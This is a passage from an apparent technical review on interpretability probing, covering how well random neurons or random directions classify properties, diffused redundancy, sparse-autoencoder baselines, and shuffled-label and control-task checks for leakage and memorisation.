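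One of the word-level tasks also appears to show overfitting. It assigns each word one of 1,272 grammatical categories, so a linear classifier on all 9,984 neurons has about 12.7 million weights to learn from 150,000 training words. Using only 792 of BERT's neurons raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.6%. Accuracy did not rise on a task with only 2,490 training examples, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was 70.0% with all neurons and 69.0% with 2,315. For the sentence tasks, however, Dalvi and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole network, which may have made the classifier's problem easier.

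In a separate experiment, they used the labels to rank neurons and found that the top 10 to 750, depending on the task, were enough to keep about 97% of the full set's performance. They did not compare these with random sets of the same size, so their results show that neurons carry overlapping information, but not that a random set would do as well as a selected one.

### Diffused redundancy in image models

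Nanda and colleagues made the random draw their main experiment three years later. They use the term "diffused redundancy" for a layer in which almost any random subset above a certain size performs about as well as the whole. Their measure starts from a tolerance τ. If f is the smallest number of random neurons whose average accuracy is at least τ times that of the full layer, then:

DR = 1 − f/d

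With τ = 0.9, a DR of 0.9 means that a random 10% of the layer's neurons is enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

The next table gives DR at τ = 0.9 for six networks trained to classify ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. The approximate number of neurons required, (1 − DR) × d, is in brackets. CIFAR100 has 100 classes of everyday things, and Flowers and Pets are the flower and cat-and-dog datasets mentioned earlier.

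| Network | Width | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.80 (77) |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) | 0.50 (192) | 0.70 (115) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 (102) | 0.50 (256) | 0.50 (256) | 0.90 (51) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 (205) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.20 (1,638) | 0.90 (205) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 (102) | 0.80 (410) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.95 (102) |
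| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 (205) | 0.80 (819) | 0.80 (819) | 0.95 (205) |

On CIFAR10, DR rises with width, but the number of neurons required stays between about 100 and 200 while width grows more than tenfold. This fits the formula for d′, in which the required number of units does not depend on width. The counts are rough because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes, with five random draws each.

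The pattern does not hold on CIFAR100 and Flowers, where the wider networks need many more neurons. The formula covers only two classes, but a probe for 100 classes needs many distinctions, and a random subset of neurons may cover some of them poorly. Nanda and colleagues found that the accuracy lost by dropping neurons came mostly from a few classes, so average accuracy can stay high even when the smaller probe misclassifies most examples of some classes.

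The networks in the table also differ in design, so the table can't isolate the effect of width. For example, ResNet50 and WideResNet50-2 have the same width, but their DR differs by 0.30 on both CIFAR100 and Flowers.

A cleaner test compared versions of ResNet50 trained with narrower last layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer got narrower, and in a layer of eight neurons, the probe needed about 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy. This is good evidence that width matters, but it doesn't show that neurons in a narrow layer overlap less, because eight neurons may be too few for accuracy to level off.

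To find out why random subsets work, Nanda and colleagues compared k random neurons with the top k principal components, which capture as much of the layer's variance as any k directions can. The random neurons did worse when k was small, but once k reached about 20% of the layer's width, their accuracy closely followed that of the components. The k components with the least variance did much worse than random neurons. So a large enough random subset seems to capture most of the strong variation in the layer, which is mainly what the tasks depend on.

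How well random neurons do depends on training as well as width. A ResNet50 trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training) needed far fewer random neurons than the standard version. Vision transformers trained on a larger set of images also showed more redundancy, though how much more depended on the task.

Attempts to change the overlap between neurons had less effect. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and with a penalty on correlations between neurons, but neither changed DR much. If correlation sets the number of neurons required, the penalty should have changed DR, so this is some evidence against that explanation. But they tried only one penalty strength, and it may have been too weak to reduce the correlations by much.

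### Text embeddings and language models since 2025

Apart from the hallucination studies, the closest recent tests in language models use text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector, or embedding. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed random dimensions from the embeddings of six encoders and tested the shortened embeddings on 26 tasks. With half the dimensions removed, the encoders kept 95% to 98% of their performance on classification and 87% to almost 100% on retrieval (finding the documents relevant to a query).

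Takeshita and colleagues reject correlation as the explanation. They trained two models further so that the correlations between dimensions weakened, and found that halving the embedding reduced performance by about the same amount throughout. This is weak evidence, however. In the model for which they show results, the average correlation stayed close to 0.09. By the formula, 384 units have about 99% of the d′² of 768 units at that level, and 94% even at 0.02. Halving an embedding should therefore reduce performance only slightly in either case, and much smaller subsets would make a better test.

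The researchers' own explanation is that many dimensions lower performance. In one encoder, E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions slightly improved the average classification score, so a random cut removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. These improvements are only a few ten-thousandths of the score, and many could be noise. The researchers also report that over 20% of the dimensions of another encoder, MPNet, are harmful on five of 13 datasets. But if an independent random 40% of dimensions appeared harmful on each dataset, about 22% would appear harmful on exactly five by chance.

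Encoders differ more when fewer dimensions are kept. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that two encoders lost very little on classification when cut to their first eight dimensions, 0.2% of the total. E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to 128 dimensions, an eighth of its size. Such cuts hurt retrieval and judgements of sentence similarity more than classification. They kept the first dimensions rather than random ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about random subsets.

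Redundancy is less clear when a model has to generate text. Takeshita and colleagues removed the first or last half of the final hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that predicts the next token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen kept 99% of its accuracy and Llama about 85%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from about 76% to between 1% and 5%.

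The SQuAD-V2 scores also changed little when the models were halved, but they provide almost no evidence about redundancy. About half of the questions in this reading test have no answer, and every halved version scored exactly 50.07%, which is what a system gets by calling every question unanswerable. The intact models scored only 51.87% and 50.12%. The generation tests also differ from probing in an important way, because the researchers cut the output weights to fit the smaller state but did not retrain them, whereas a probe on random neurons gets new weights.

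Some evidence suggests that language models also use neurons redundantly, which a probe alone can't show. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six neurons involved in predicting what follows "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers and tested every subset of the group. One neuron had a strong effect alone, and adding a second almost restored the full group's behaviour. Yet removing the strong neuron from the full group barely changed the prediction, because the others largely made up for it. The amount of redundancy varied between groups.

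## How accurate is a probe built on random directions?

A probe on random directions can score from near chance to as high as a probe on the full layer, depending on how the layer's noise is distributed and whether the researcher selected the directions. In an idealised layer with equal noise in every direction, a probe on 64 random directions out of 4,096 has an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with 0.998 for the full layer. Choosing the best 64 axes of a randomly rotated layer raises this to about 0.84. Random directions usually score higher in real layers. In tests on two language models, the best single direction out of more than 70,000 random ones classified 64% to 72% of examples correctly, compared with 70% to 81% for the best trained feature.

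### Three baselines with one name

Researchers use the term "random directions" for three experiments. In a random projection, they draw k random directions and fit the probe to the k resulting columns, with no selection. In a random pool, they draw many more than k directions and use a selection rule to keep the best k. In a random rotation, they multiply the layer's activations by a random d × d orthogonal matrix, which turns the axes without changing any length or angle, and then run the usual selection on the d new axes.

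Only a pool or a rotation gives the random directions the same benefit of selection as the neurons. The rotation is the closest match because it offers exactly one candidate per neuron, whereas a pool larger than d offers more. A rotation also leaves the dense probe's score unchanged if the penalty depends only on the squared length of the weight vector, because the weights can rotate with the layer. Any change in the sparse probe's score must then come from the change of axes.

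Such a test is meant to show whether the neuron basis is privileged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when the architecture makes its directions special, for example through an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Otherwise, the axes are arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) illustrates this with a two-layer network that has no activation function, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotating the first layer's output by any orthogonal matrix O and undoing the rotation in the next layer gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. A single neuron in such a network could therefore represent anything. An activation function between the two layers prevents this, because the next layer generally can't undo a rotation applied before the activation function.

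By this definition, feed-forward units form a privileged basis but the entries of the residual stream do not, so Gurnee and colleagues probe only the feed-forward units. But the architecture only encourages features to align with neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that they often don't. If features do align, a property should be easier to read from a few neurons than from a few other axes, and a probe can test this.

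### How much do k random directions keep?

Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction of the layer, and let μ be the vector from one class mean to the other. The best linear probe on the full layer reads along μ, so its effect size d′ is the length of μ. In a randomly rotated layer, the d axes share the squared length of μ between them, and no axis gets more than another on average. Any k of them therefore hold about k/d of it. The noise along each axis is still 1, so:

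d′²(k) ≈ (k/d) × d′²(full)

In a layer with d = 4,096 and a full d′ of 4, a probe on the whole layer has an AUROC of 0.998. A probe on k = 64 random directions keeps 1/64 of the squared effect size, or 16/64 = 0.25, which gives a d′ of 0.5 and an AUROC of about 0.64. Across different draws of 64 directions, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.01.

In the rotated layer, the effect sizes of single axes roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4/√4,096 = 0.0625. The 64 axes with the largest absolute effect sizes therefore account for about 12% of the total squared effect size, compared with 1.6% for 64 unselected axes. The next table compares k unselected directions with the best k axes of a rotated layer.

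| k | Share kept, unselected | AUROC, unselected | Share kept, best k | AUROC, best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.57 | 4% | 0.71 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 0.64 | 12% | 0.84 |
| 256 | 6% | 0.76 | 32% | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 25% | 0.92 | 72% | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0.998 | 100% | 0.998 |

The columns for the best k assume that axes are selected by their true effect sizes. With limited data, the scores would be somewhat lower.

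The table shows why a random projection can't test whether neurons are special. In a layer whose neuron basis is no different from any random rotation, the best 64 neurons would score 0.84 and 64 random directions would score 0.64. All of this 0.20 gap comes from selection, but a researcher might take it as evidence for a privileged basis. Selecting from a larger pool widens the gap further, and the best 64 of 65,536 random directions would reach about 0.88 in the same layer.

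Random neurons also keep k/d of the squared effect size on average when the noise is equal and independent, but they can score very differently from random directions. If the whole signal is in one neuron, a draw of 64 neurons has a 1 in 64 chance of including it, and the average AUROC is about 0.51. Each set of 64 random directions picks up a little of that neuron's signal and gives an AUROC of 0.64. If random directions clearly outscore random neurons, that is a sign that a few neurons hold much of the signal.

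### Layers with uneven noise

The k/d rule gives too low an estimate for a layer whose activations occupy only part of the available space. In the extreme case, the activations lie in a subspace of r dimensions. Each activation vector is then a = Bz, where z has r entries and B is a fixed d × r matrix. Projecting onto k random directions multiplies a by a k × d matrix R, which gives (RB)z. If k is at least r, RB has rank r for practically every random draw, so a linear map can recover z exactly. Any linear probe on the full layer therefore has an equivalent on the k directions that gives the same outputs.

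Real layers lie between these two cases. They have some variance in every direction but much more in a few. Suppose the signal lies along a single direction in which the noise variance is λ times as large as in each of the others. A random projection keeps about k/d of that direction's squared length, while the ordinary noise in each column stays the same. The share of the squared effect size that survives is about:

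λk / (d + (λ − 1)k)

With λ = 1 this is k/d again. When λk is much larger than d, the share is close to 1.

This formula roughly predicts how well a random projection would work in the medical models. In PMC-LLaMA, the first principal component holds 77% of the variance. If the remaining 23% were spread evenly over the other 11,007 directions, λ would be about 37,000. Ten random directions would then keep about 97% of the component's squared effect size and score almost as well as the component. That would explain Vankadaru and colleagues' claim that random projections preserve most of the detection performance.

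High-variance directions make a random-direction probe less accurate when the signal lies in other directions. Each random column then contains a lot of unrelated variation, and the probe needs roughly one extra column to cancel each high-variance direction. As a result, a probe on a small random projection can almost entirely miss a property that depends on low-variance directions, even if a dense probe reads it easily.

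### What does the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantee?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the usual justification for random projections. It states that for any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map to k dimensions that changes every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common version requires:

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

A random projection, rescaled by √(d/k), has this property with high probability once k is slightly larger. The bound does not depend on the width d, so a layer of ten thousand units requires the same number of directions as one of ten million.

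For Meditron's 20,912 answers, the bound requires about 8,500 directions for a tolerance of 10%, and the layer has only 11,008 units. A tolerance of 50% still requires about 480 directions.

The lemma also concerns distances, whereas a classifier's accuracy depends on the distance between the classes relative to the noise along the same direction. In the worked example with 64 directions out of 4,096, rescaling restores the squared distance between the class means to about 16, as we would expect from the lemma. But it also raises the noise variance in each remaining direction from 1 to 64, so the ratio of squared distance to noise variance stays at 16/64, or 0.25. The AUROC therefore still falls from 0.998 to 0.64, which is consistent with both the lemma and the k/d rule.

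In this example, the distance between two activation vectors is a very weak indicator of whether they belong to the same class. The average squared distance is about 8,192 for two vectors from the same class and about 8,208 for two from different classes. A map could preserve every distance to within 1% and still erase that difference.

The lemma is more useful when the classes are far apart compared with the length of the activation vectors. If a linear boundary leaves a margin of γ times that length on each side, then on the order of ln n/γ² random directions should preserve the separation. In the worked example, a typical vector has length 64 and lies 2 units from the boundary, so γ is about 0.03. With 20,000 examples, the estimate is about 10,000 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the layer.

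### A projection as a test of compression

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a random projection to check dense probes in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They asked language models how responsible a person in a story was for a bad outcome, and recorded the hidden state just before the model answered. Linear probes then predicted five properties of the story from that state, such as whether the person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm.

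The paper compares the probes with three controls: one with shuffled labels, one using only the words of the story, and one that projects the hidden state onto 64 random directions. It correctly describes the projection as a test of how much a probe can still decode after compression to 64 features, and marks chance separately at 50%.

Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the shuffled-label probes stayed near chance. The full probes "generally" beat the random projection, but not always. If noise were equal in all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, projecting onto 64 random directions would cut a balanced accuracy of 90% to about 56%. If the projection instead scored close to the full probe at layers where the full probe does well, that would suggest a much more compressible state. However, Yu and colleagues plot the projection scores without listing them, and some exceptions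 could come from early layers where neither probe performs well.

The comparison also can't show whether any axes are special, because the full probe uses the entire hidden state and neither side involves selection.

### The best of many random directions

The most direct evidence on selected random directions comes from work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations.

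Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three versions with random parts:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The encoder learns.
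- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions are random and stay fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers then used mean difference to select the best feature for each task, including sentiment, profession, language and news topic, and fitted a probe to it. The abstract reports an accuracy of 0.69 for the random baseline and 0.72 for the trained autoencoder. The 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which had a learned encoder. Because a sparse probe reads feature activations, which depend on the encoder, this result doesn't show that random directions do almost as well as learned ones. The decoder directions also weren't uniformly random, since the researchers drew them to match the covariance of real activations.

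Only the Frozen Encoder is a random-direction baseline for a probe. The next table gives the accuracy of probes that use one selected feature from BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 features active at a time. These autoencoders have 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B.

| Model and layer | Trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
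| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.713 |

The best random encoder direction scores 0.05 to 0.08 below the best trained feature. With five features instead of one, the gap is 0.08 to 0.12. The abstract's gap of 0.03 is the smallest in the Frozen Decoder column, and the same baseline is about 0.08 behind in the other two layers. The estimates are noisy, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 over three training runs. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of the 30 one-feature comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made across all the layers, autoencoder types and random versions they tested.

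Random directions still do surprisingly well. If noise were equal in every direction of a layer with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with μ. Even for a property with a full-layer d′ of 4, that direction would classify only about 57% of examples correctly. The actual accuracies of 64% and 72% suggest that much of the information useful for these tasks lies in a few strong directions, which many random directions partly capture.

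Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate the score, because some of tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. Unlike a chance match with shuffled labels, a random direction that happens to point partly towards μ will also predict the label on new examples. Its held-out score is still not evidence that training discovered a feature for the concept.

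*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) made a similar comparison on clinical trials and also looked at how many random directions a probe needs. Shen took the hidden state after layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and built three sets of features: 65,536 from a trained sparse autoencoder, 65,536 random directions, and the 4,096 entries of the hidden state. He calls these entries neurons, although they belong to the residual stream. In each set he kept only the strongest activations on each token and recorded which features appeared anywhere in a trial's protocol.

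He then trained an L1 probe on these features to predict whether the trial would finish or stop early. To predict the number of participants, he used the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

| Features | Number used, completion | Balanced accuracy | Number used, participants | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 162 | 64.8% | 107 | 363 |
| Random directions | 162 | 62.9% | 107 | 379 |
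| Random directions, all that the Lasso kept | – | – | 408 | 361 |
| Hidden-state entries | 92 | 56.9% | 28 | 383 |

In predicting trial completion, the autoencoder's lead over random directions is within the margin of error. In predicting the number of participants, random directions match the autoencoder's 107 features only when the probe can use 408 of them. With 107 random directions, the probe barely beats guessing the median for every trial, which has a mean error of 382 participants. The trained features therefore seem to help mainly by capturing the same information in fewer features, although even the best probe here improves on the median guess by only about 20 participants.

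After Shen removed features that appeared in too few or too many protocols, the completion probe could choose from 38,115 random directions but only 96 hidden-state entries. The poor result for the entries therefore does not show that they are worse than random axes. A random rotation of the 4,096 entries would have given a fair comparison. The autoencoder's result is more impressive in this respect, because its probe had a pool of only 1,520 features.

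For each of 167 expert-labelled attributes of trials, such as pregnancy or allergy, Shen also picked the single best feature from each set and scored it on held-out trials. The average F1 was 0.40 for the autoencoder, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for hidden-state entries. This test is harder for random directions than the trial completion test, because a probe with one input can't combine many weak signals as a probe with 162 inputs can.

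The trained features were also easier to describe, and prediction accuracy alone would not have shown most of this difference. A language model wrote a name for each feature in the completion probe, and a second model used the name to identify passages where the feature was active. The second model succeeded for 46% of the autoencoder features and 20% of the random directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, about 30% of the features with random encoder directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and trained features averaged 0.90.

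### Rotating the whole layer

Vision researchers were already using random rotations in 2017, when Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested in *Network Dissection* whether single units of an image classifier respond to recognisable concepts more often than other axes do. As they rotated the layer further from its original basis, fewer units matched a concept, even though a dense classifier could use the rotated layer just as well. The layer's interpretability therefore depended on the choice of axes.

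*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared several copies of ResNet20, a small image classifier, trained from different random starting points, by measuring how well their neurons matched. The copies were significantly more alike in their original bases than after a random rotation, and the similarity fell gradually as the rotation increased. Rotation should have made no difference if the axes were arbitrary.

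However, the match between neurons in separately trained networks is far from perfect. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* found that a looser measure of similarity suggests the networks differ only in the order of their neurons, but that this agreement disappears when one compares the neurons individually. Neurons can match poorly and still match better than random axes do.

There is also evidence that the activation function causes the alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the usual functions with ones that favour different directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the neurons.

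In the closest test for sparse probes on language models, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same selection method to individual neurons and to random mixtures of neurons. The selected neurons predicted the features better, so their advantage did not come from selection alone. The mixtures came from Gaussian random matrices, which only approximate a rotation because their axes are not exactly at right angles and they stretch some directions more than others. The test covered a broad set of features, but these were mostly linguistic and factual, and a property such as hallucination could depend much less on the neuron basis.

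## How well does a probe do on shuffled labels, and when does it beat chance?

A probe trained on shuffled labels scores at chance on average on held-out examples, as long as the researcher chose its units without using those examples. It can score anywhere from just above chance to perfect on its training examples, depending mainly on how many units it uses. Leakage produces the most misleading results. With 100 examples, if a researcher ranks 10,000 meaningless units on all the data and only then splits the data for testing, a probe trained on the top ten can reach a held-out AUROC of about 0.9.

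The chance level also depends on how the researcher shuffles the labels. For AUROC, it is 0.5 when the labels move freely between examples, but it can be higher when the shuffle preserves some of the labels' structure. Scores from individual shuffles can vary around this level by 0.1 or more in a small dataset.

### Fitting random labels in the training data

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often a linear boundary can separate points with random labels. Take n points in k dimensions, in general position, which means that no k of them lie on a common plane through the origin. With two labels there are 2ⁿ possible labelings. A boundary through the origin can separate this many of them:

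C(n, k) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients "n − 1 choose i" for i = 0 to k − 1]

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling remains separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work only if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, and that requirement reduces the dimension by one. So C(n + 1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

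If n is at most k, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so the boundary can separate all 2ⁿ labelings. At n = 2k, it includes exactly half of them, so half of all labelings are separable. Beyond n = 2k, the separable share falls quickly, especially when k is large.

A probe's constant term counts as one extra dimension, so a probe on 16 units can fit any labeling of 17 examples and half the labelings of 34, but only about two in a trillion labelings of 100. A probe on 4,096 units can fit any labeling of 4,097 examples and half the labelings of 8,194.

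In the medical hallucination study, a dense probe on Meditron's full layer could separate half of all possible labelings of 22,018 examples, but each fold has only about 16,700 training answers. Without a penalty on its weights, the probe could therefore almost certainly classify every training answer correctly even if the labels were random. The same is true of dense probes on the other three models.

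A probe that can't separate random labels perfectly still beats chance on its training data. For a linear discriminant with no penalty and equal classes, the effect size it appears to have is roughly:

d′²(train) ≈ (4k/n) / (1 − k/n)

The 4k/n term is the same estimation error that makes dense probes overfit. This error lowers the score on new examples and raises it on the training examples. The next table uses n = 16,700.

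| Units | Examples at which half of labelings are separable | Training AUROC on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 1,002 | 0.60 |
| 4,096 | 8,194 | 0.79 |
| 11,008 | 22,018 | 0.98 |

With 4,096 units, the training score on random labels is about as high as the held-out score that 500 random Meditron units get with the true labels. The last row is below 1 because a linear discriminant is not designed to find a perfect boundary, even when one exists. A small dataset raises the training score on random labels further, and with 100 training examples, 16 units would already reach about 0.73. A training score is therefore hard to interpret without a shuffled-label training score for comparison.

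### Choosing the units before splitting the data

Held-out scores avoid this problem if the researcher selects the units inside each training fold. The shuffled test labels are then unrelated to anything the probe has learned, so the probe's average held-out AUROC is 0.5 for any width, k or selection rule.

One small exception is that removing test examples changes the class balance of the training set, which can push the score below chance. In an extreme case, the classes are equal in size, each example is tested in turn, and the probe always predicts the more common label in its training set. Removing an example makes its label less common in the training set, so the probe always predicts the wrong label and its accuracy is 0%.

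If the researcher ranks the units on all the data first, the held-out average rises above chance. An uninformative unit has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of:

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 examples per class, this is 0.058. Among 10,000 such units, the one farthest from 0.5 in either direction is typically about four standard deviations away. If a low AUROC counts as much as a high one, the best unit scores about 0.73 by luck. With 500 examples per class, the standard deviation is 0.018 and the best unit scores about 0.57.

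Cross-validation afterwards does not remove this luck, because the unit's accidental difference between the classes appears in both the training and test folds. The luck also adds up across units, as rough calculations for ten units show.

| Examples per class | Best single unit | Ten best units, ranked on all the data | Ten best units, ranked inside each fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
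| 500 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

These figures assume that the units are independent. Neurons in a real layer are correlated, so a search through 10,000 of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky match. But the best score falls slowly as that number shrinks. With 50 examples per class, 1,000 independent units would give a best score of about 0.70, and 100 would give about 0.66.

With a large dataset, chance inflates the score of a single selected unit less than that of a set of several hundred. With Meditron's 20,912 answers, the best of 11,008 independent uninformative units would score only about 0.52. The best 500 together would reach a held-out AUROC of about 0.66 if the researcher ranked them on all the answers, including the held-out ones. This leakage would inflate a score on the true labels much less, because the ranking would then depend mostly on real differences between units.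 A little leakage could still matter for lifts as small as the 0.002 to 0.007 in the medical study.

Biologists made the same mistake when they began to classify tumours by the activity of thousands of genes. Several studies had reported almost no prediction error using only a few genes. Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that these estimates did not account for how the genes were selected, because the researchers had used the test samples to help choose them. The cross-validated error on two published datasets was no longer zero once they repeated the selection inside each fold. Gene and neuron datasets both typically have many more candidates to select from than examples.

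A shuffled-label run can reveal this kind of leak if it repeats the researcher's whole procedure, including the mistake. If any label could move to any example and the average AUROC over many shuffles is clearly above 0.5, test examples have probably influenced the probe. If the researcher keeps the units chosen with the true labels and shuffles only before the final fit, the average will be close to 0.5 and the run won't reveal the leak.

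### Does sparsity prevent memorisation?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity to memorise, which is correct for the weights. A probe on ten units has ten weights and a constant, so 22 is the largest number of examples for which it can fit half of all labelings. But the selection rule also uses the labels to pick the ten units, and it has many more sets of units to pick from than the number of weights suggests.

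There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 units from 10,000, so the choice adds about 111 bits of freedom. For comparison, recording which 50 of 100 examples are positive takes about 96 bits.

By Cover's formula, a fixed set of ten units has about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of separating random labels on 100 examples. Multiplying by the number of possible sets gives an expected 8 × 10¹⁶ sets that separate the labels perfectly. The sets overlap, so this average doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular labeling, but it makes a perfect fit quite plausible.

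By the same calculation, the expected number of perfect sets falls below one at about 160 examples and is practically zero at 1,000. Selecting the units from 10,000 candidates therefore raises the number of examples that a ten-unit probe could plausibly memorise from about 22 to at most about 160.

Real selection rules will usually fall well short of that limit, because they do not search all the sets. Ranking units one at a time finds units that each match the labels slightly, but may miss a combination that matches them perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues' optimal solver searches combinations, but only among 50 candidates per layer, so choosing ten gives it about 33 bits of freedom. They had already used the labels to pick those 50 by mean difference, so the whole procedure had more than 33 bits.

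Their argument is therefore reasonable for datasets with thousands of examples. It is much weaker for a rare property with only a hundred or so examples, where a researcher may be most tempted to use all of them for the ranking.

### Random labels that stay with a word

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* as a harder test than a free shuffle. In a control task, each word keeps its random label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the word and remembering the label.

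Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the real tags. The same words recur in the held-out sentences, so a probe can score far above chance on those sentences without any leakage. Its accuracy is limited because it can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training.

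Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The next table gives their results in percent for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, reduced to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
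| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units also does nearly as well on the random task. Its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe that only memorized each word's usual tag might do about as well. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably help.

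The probe in the second row is the closest to a sparse probe, since it passes all the information through ten numbers, and it still gets 64.0% on the control task. But each of those numbers is a learned mixture of the whole layer. A probe on ten single neurons would have far fewer weights to tell words apart, though it might still gain some accuracy on a control task if the selection rule picked neurons that respond to a few very common words.

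Control accuracy also depends on the layer. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe had an accuracy of 96.6% and a selectivity of 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer, making it slightly less accurate but more selective than on the first. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the probe's slightly higher accuracy there may come partly from recognising words.

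Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised this dependence as an objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, with a method that has no separate probe and instead learns a prompt prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. They also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, from which a good method should extract very little. Accuracies are in percent.

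| Method | Part of speech, trained | Control, trained | Selectivity, trained | Part of speech, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

On the network with random weights, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.58%. The ordinary probes do much better there, which suggests that they learn more of the task themselves. Selectivity still makes prompting look like the worst method, because prompting learns the random labels best.

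The control task is meant to measure what a probe can learn on its own, so control accuracy should be about the same on both networks. For logistic regression, however, it falls from 48.75% on one to 35.76% on the other. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

This is a strong objection to ranking methods by selectivity. It matters less when a researcher uses a control task as a baseline for one probe on one layer. The researcher then wants to know how much of the probe's score on the real task could come from recognising words in that layer, and the answer ought to depend on how easily the words can be identified from it.

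### When chance is not one half

The simplest exception is a task with more than two classes. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained dense probes to predict whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contradicts itself. Every question appears once with each label, so chance accuracy is one third. With shuffled labels, the probes' accuracy averaged 0.332 across 13 language models, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 for the true labels. The standard deviation of 0.013 is about what sampling error alone would produce with a test set of 1,435 examples.

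Chance accuracy can also be higher than the number of classes suggests. In one task from *Refit the Probe*, the probe predicts the current nesting depth in a sequence of brackets. This is the task with a control accuracy of about 0.24, although there are 11 possible depths and a uniform guess is right only about 9% of the time. The shuffle moved whole sequences of labels, so each label kept its position, and position helps predict depth. The first few brackets can't be deeply nested, and depth is always odd at odd positions because it changes by one at each bracket.

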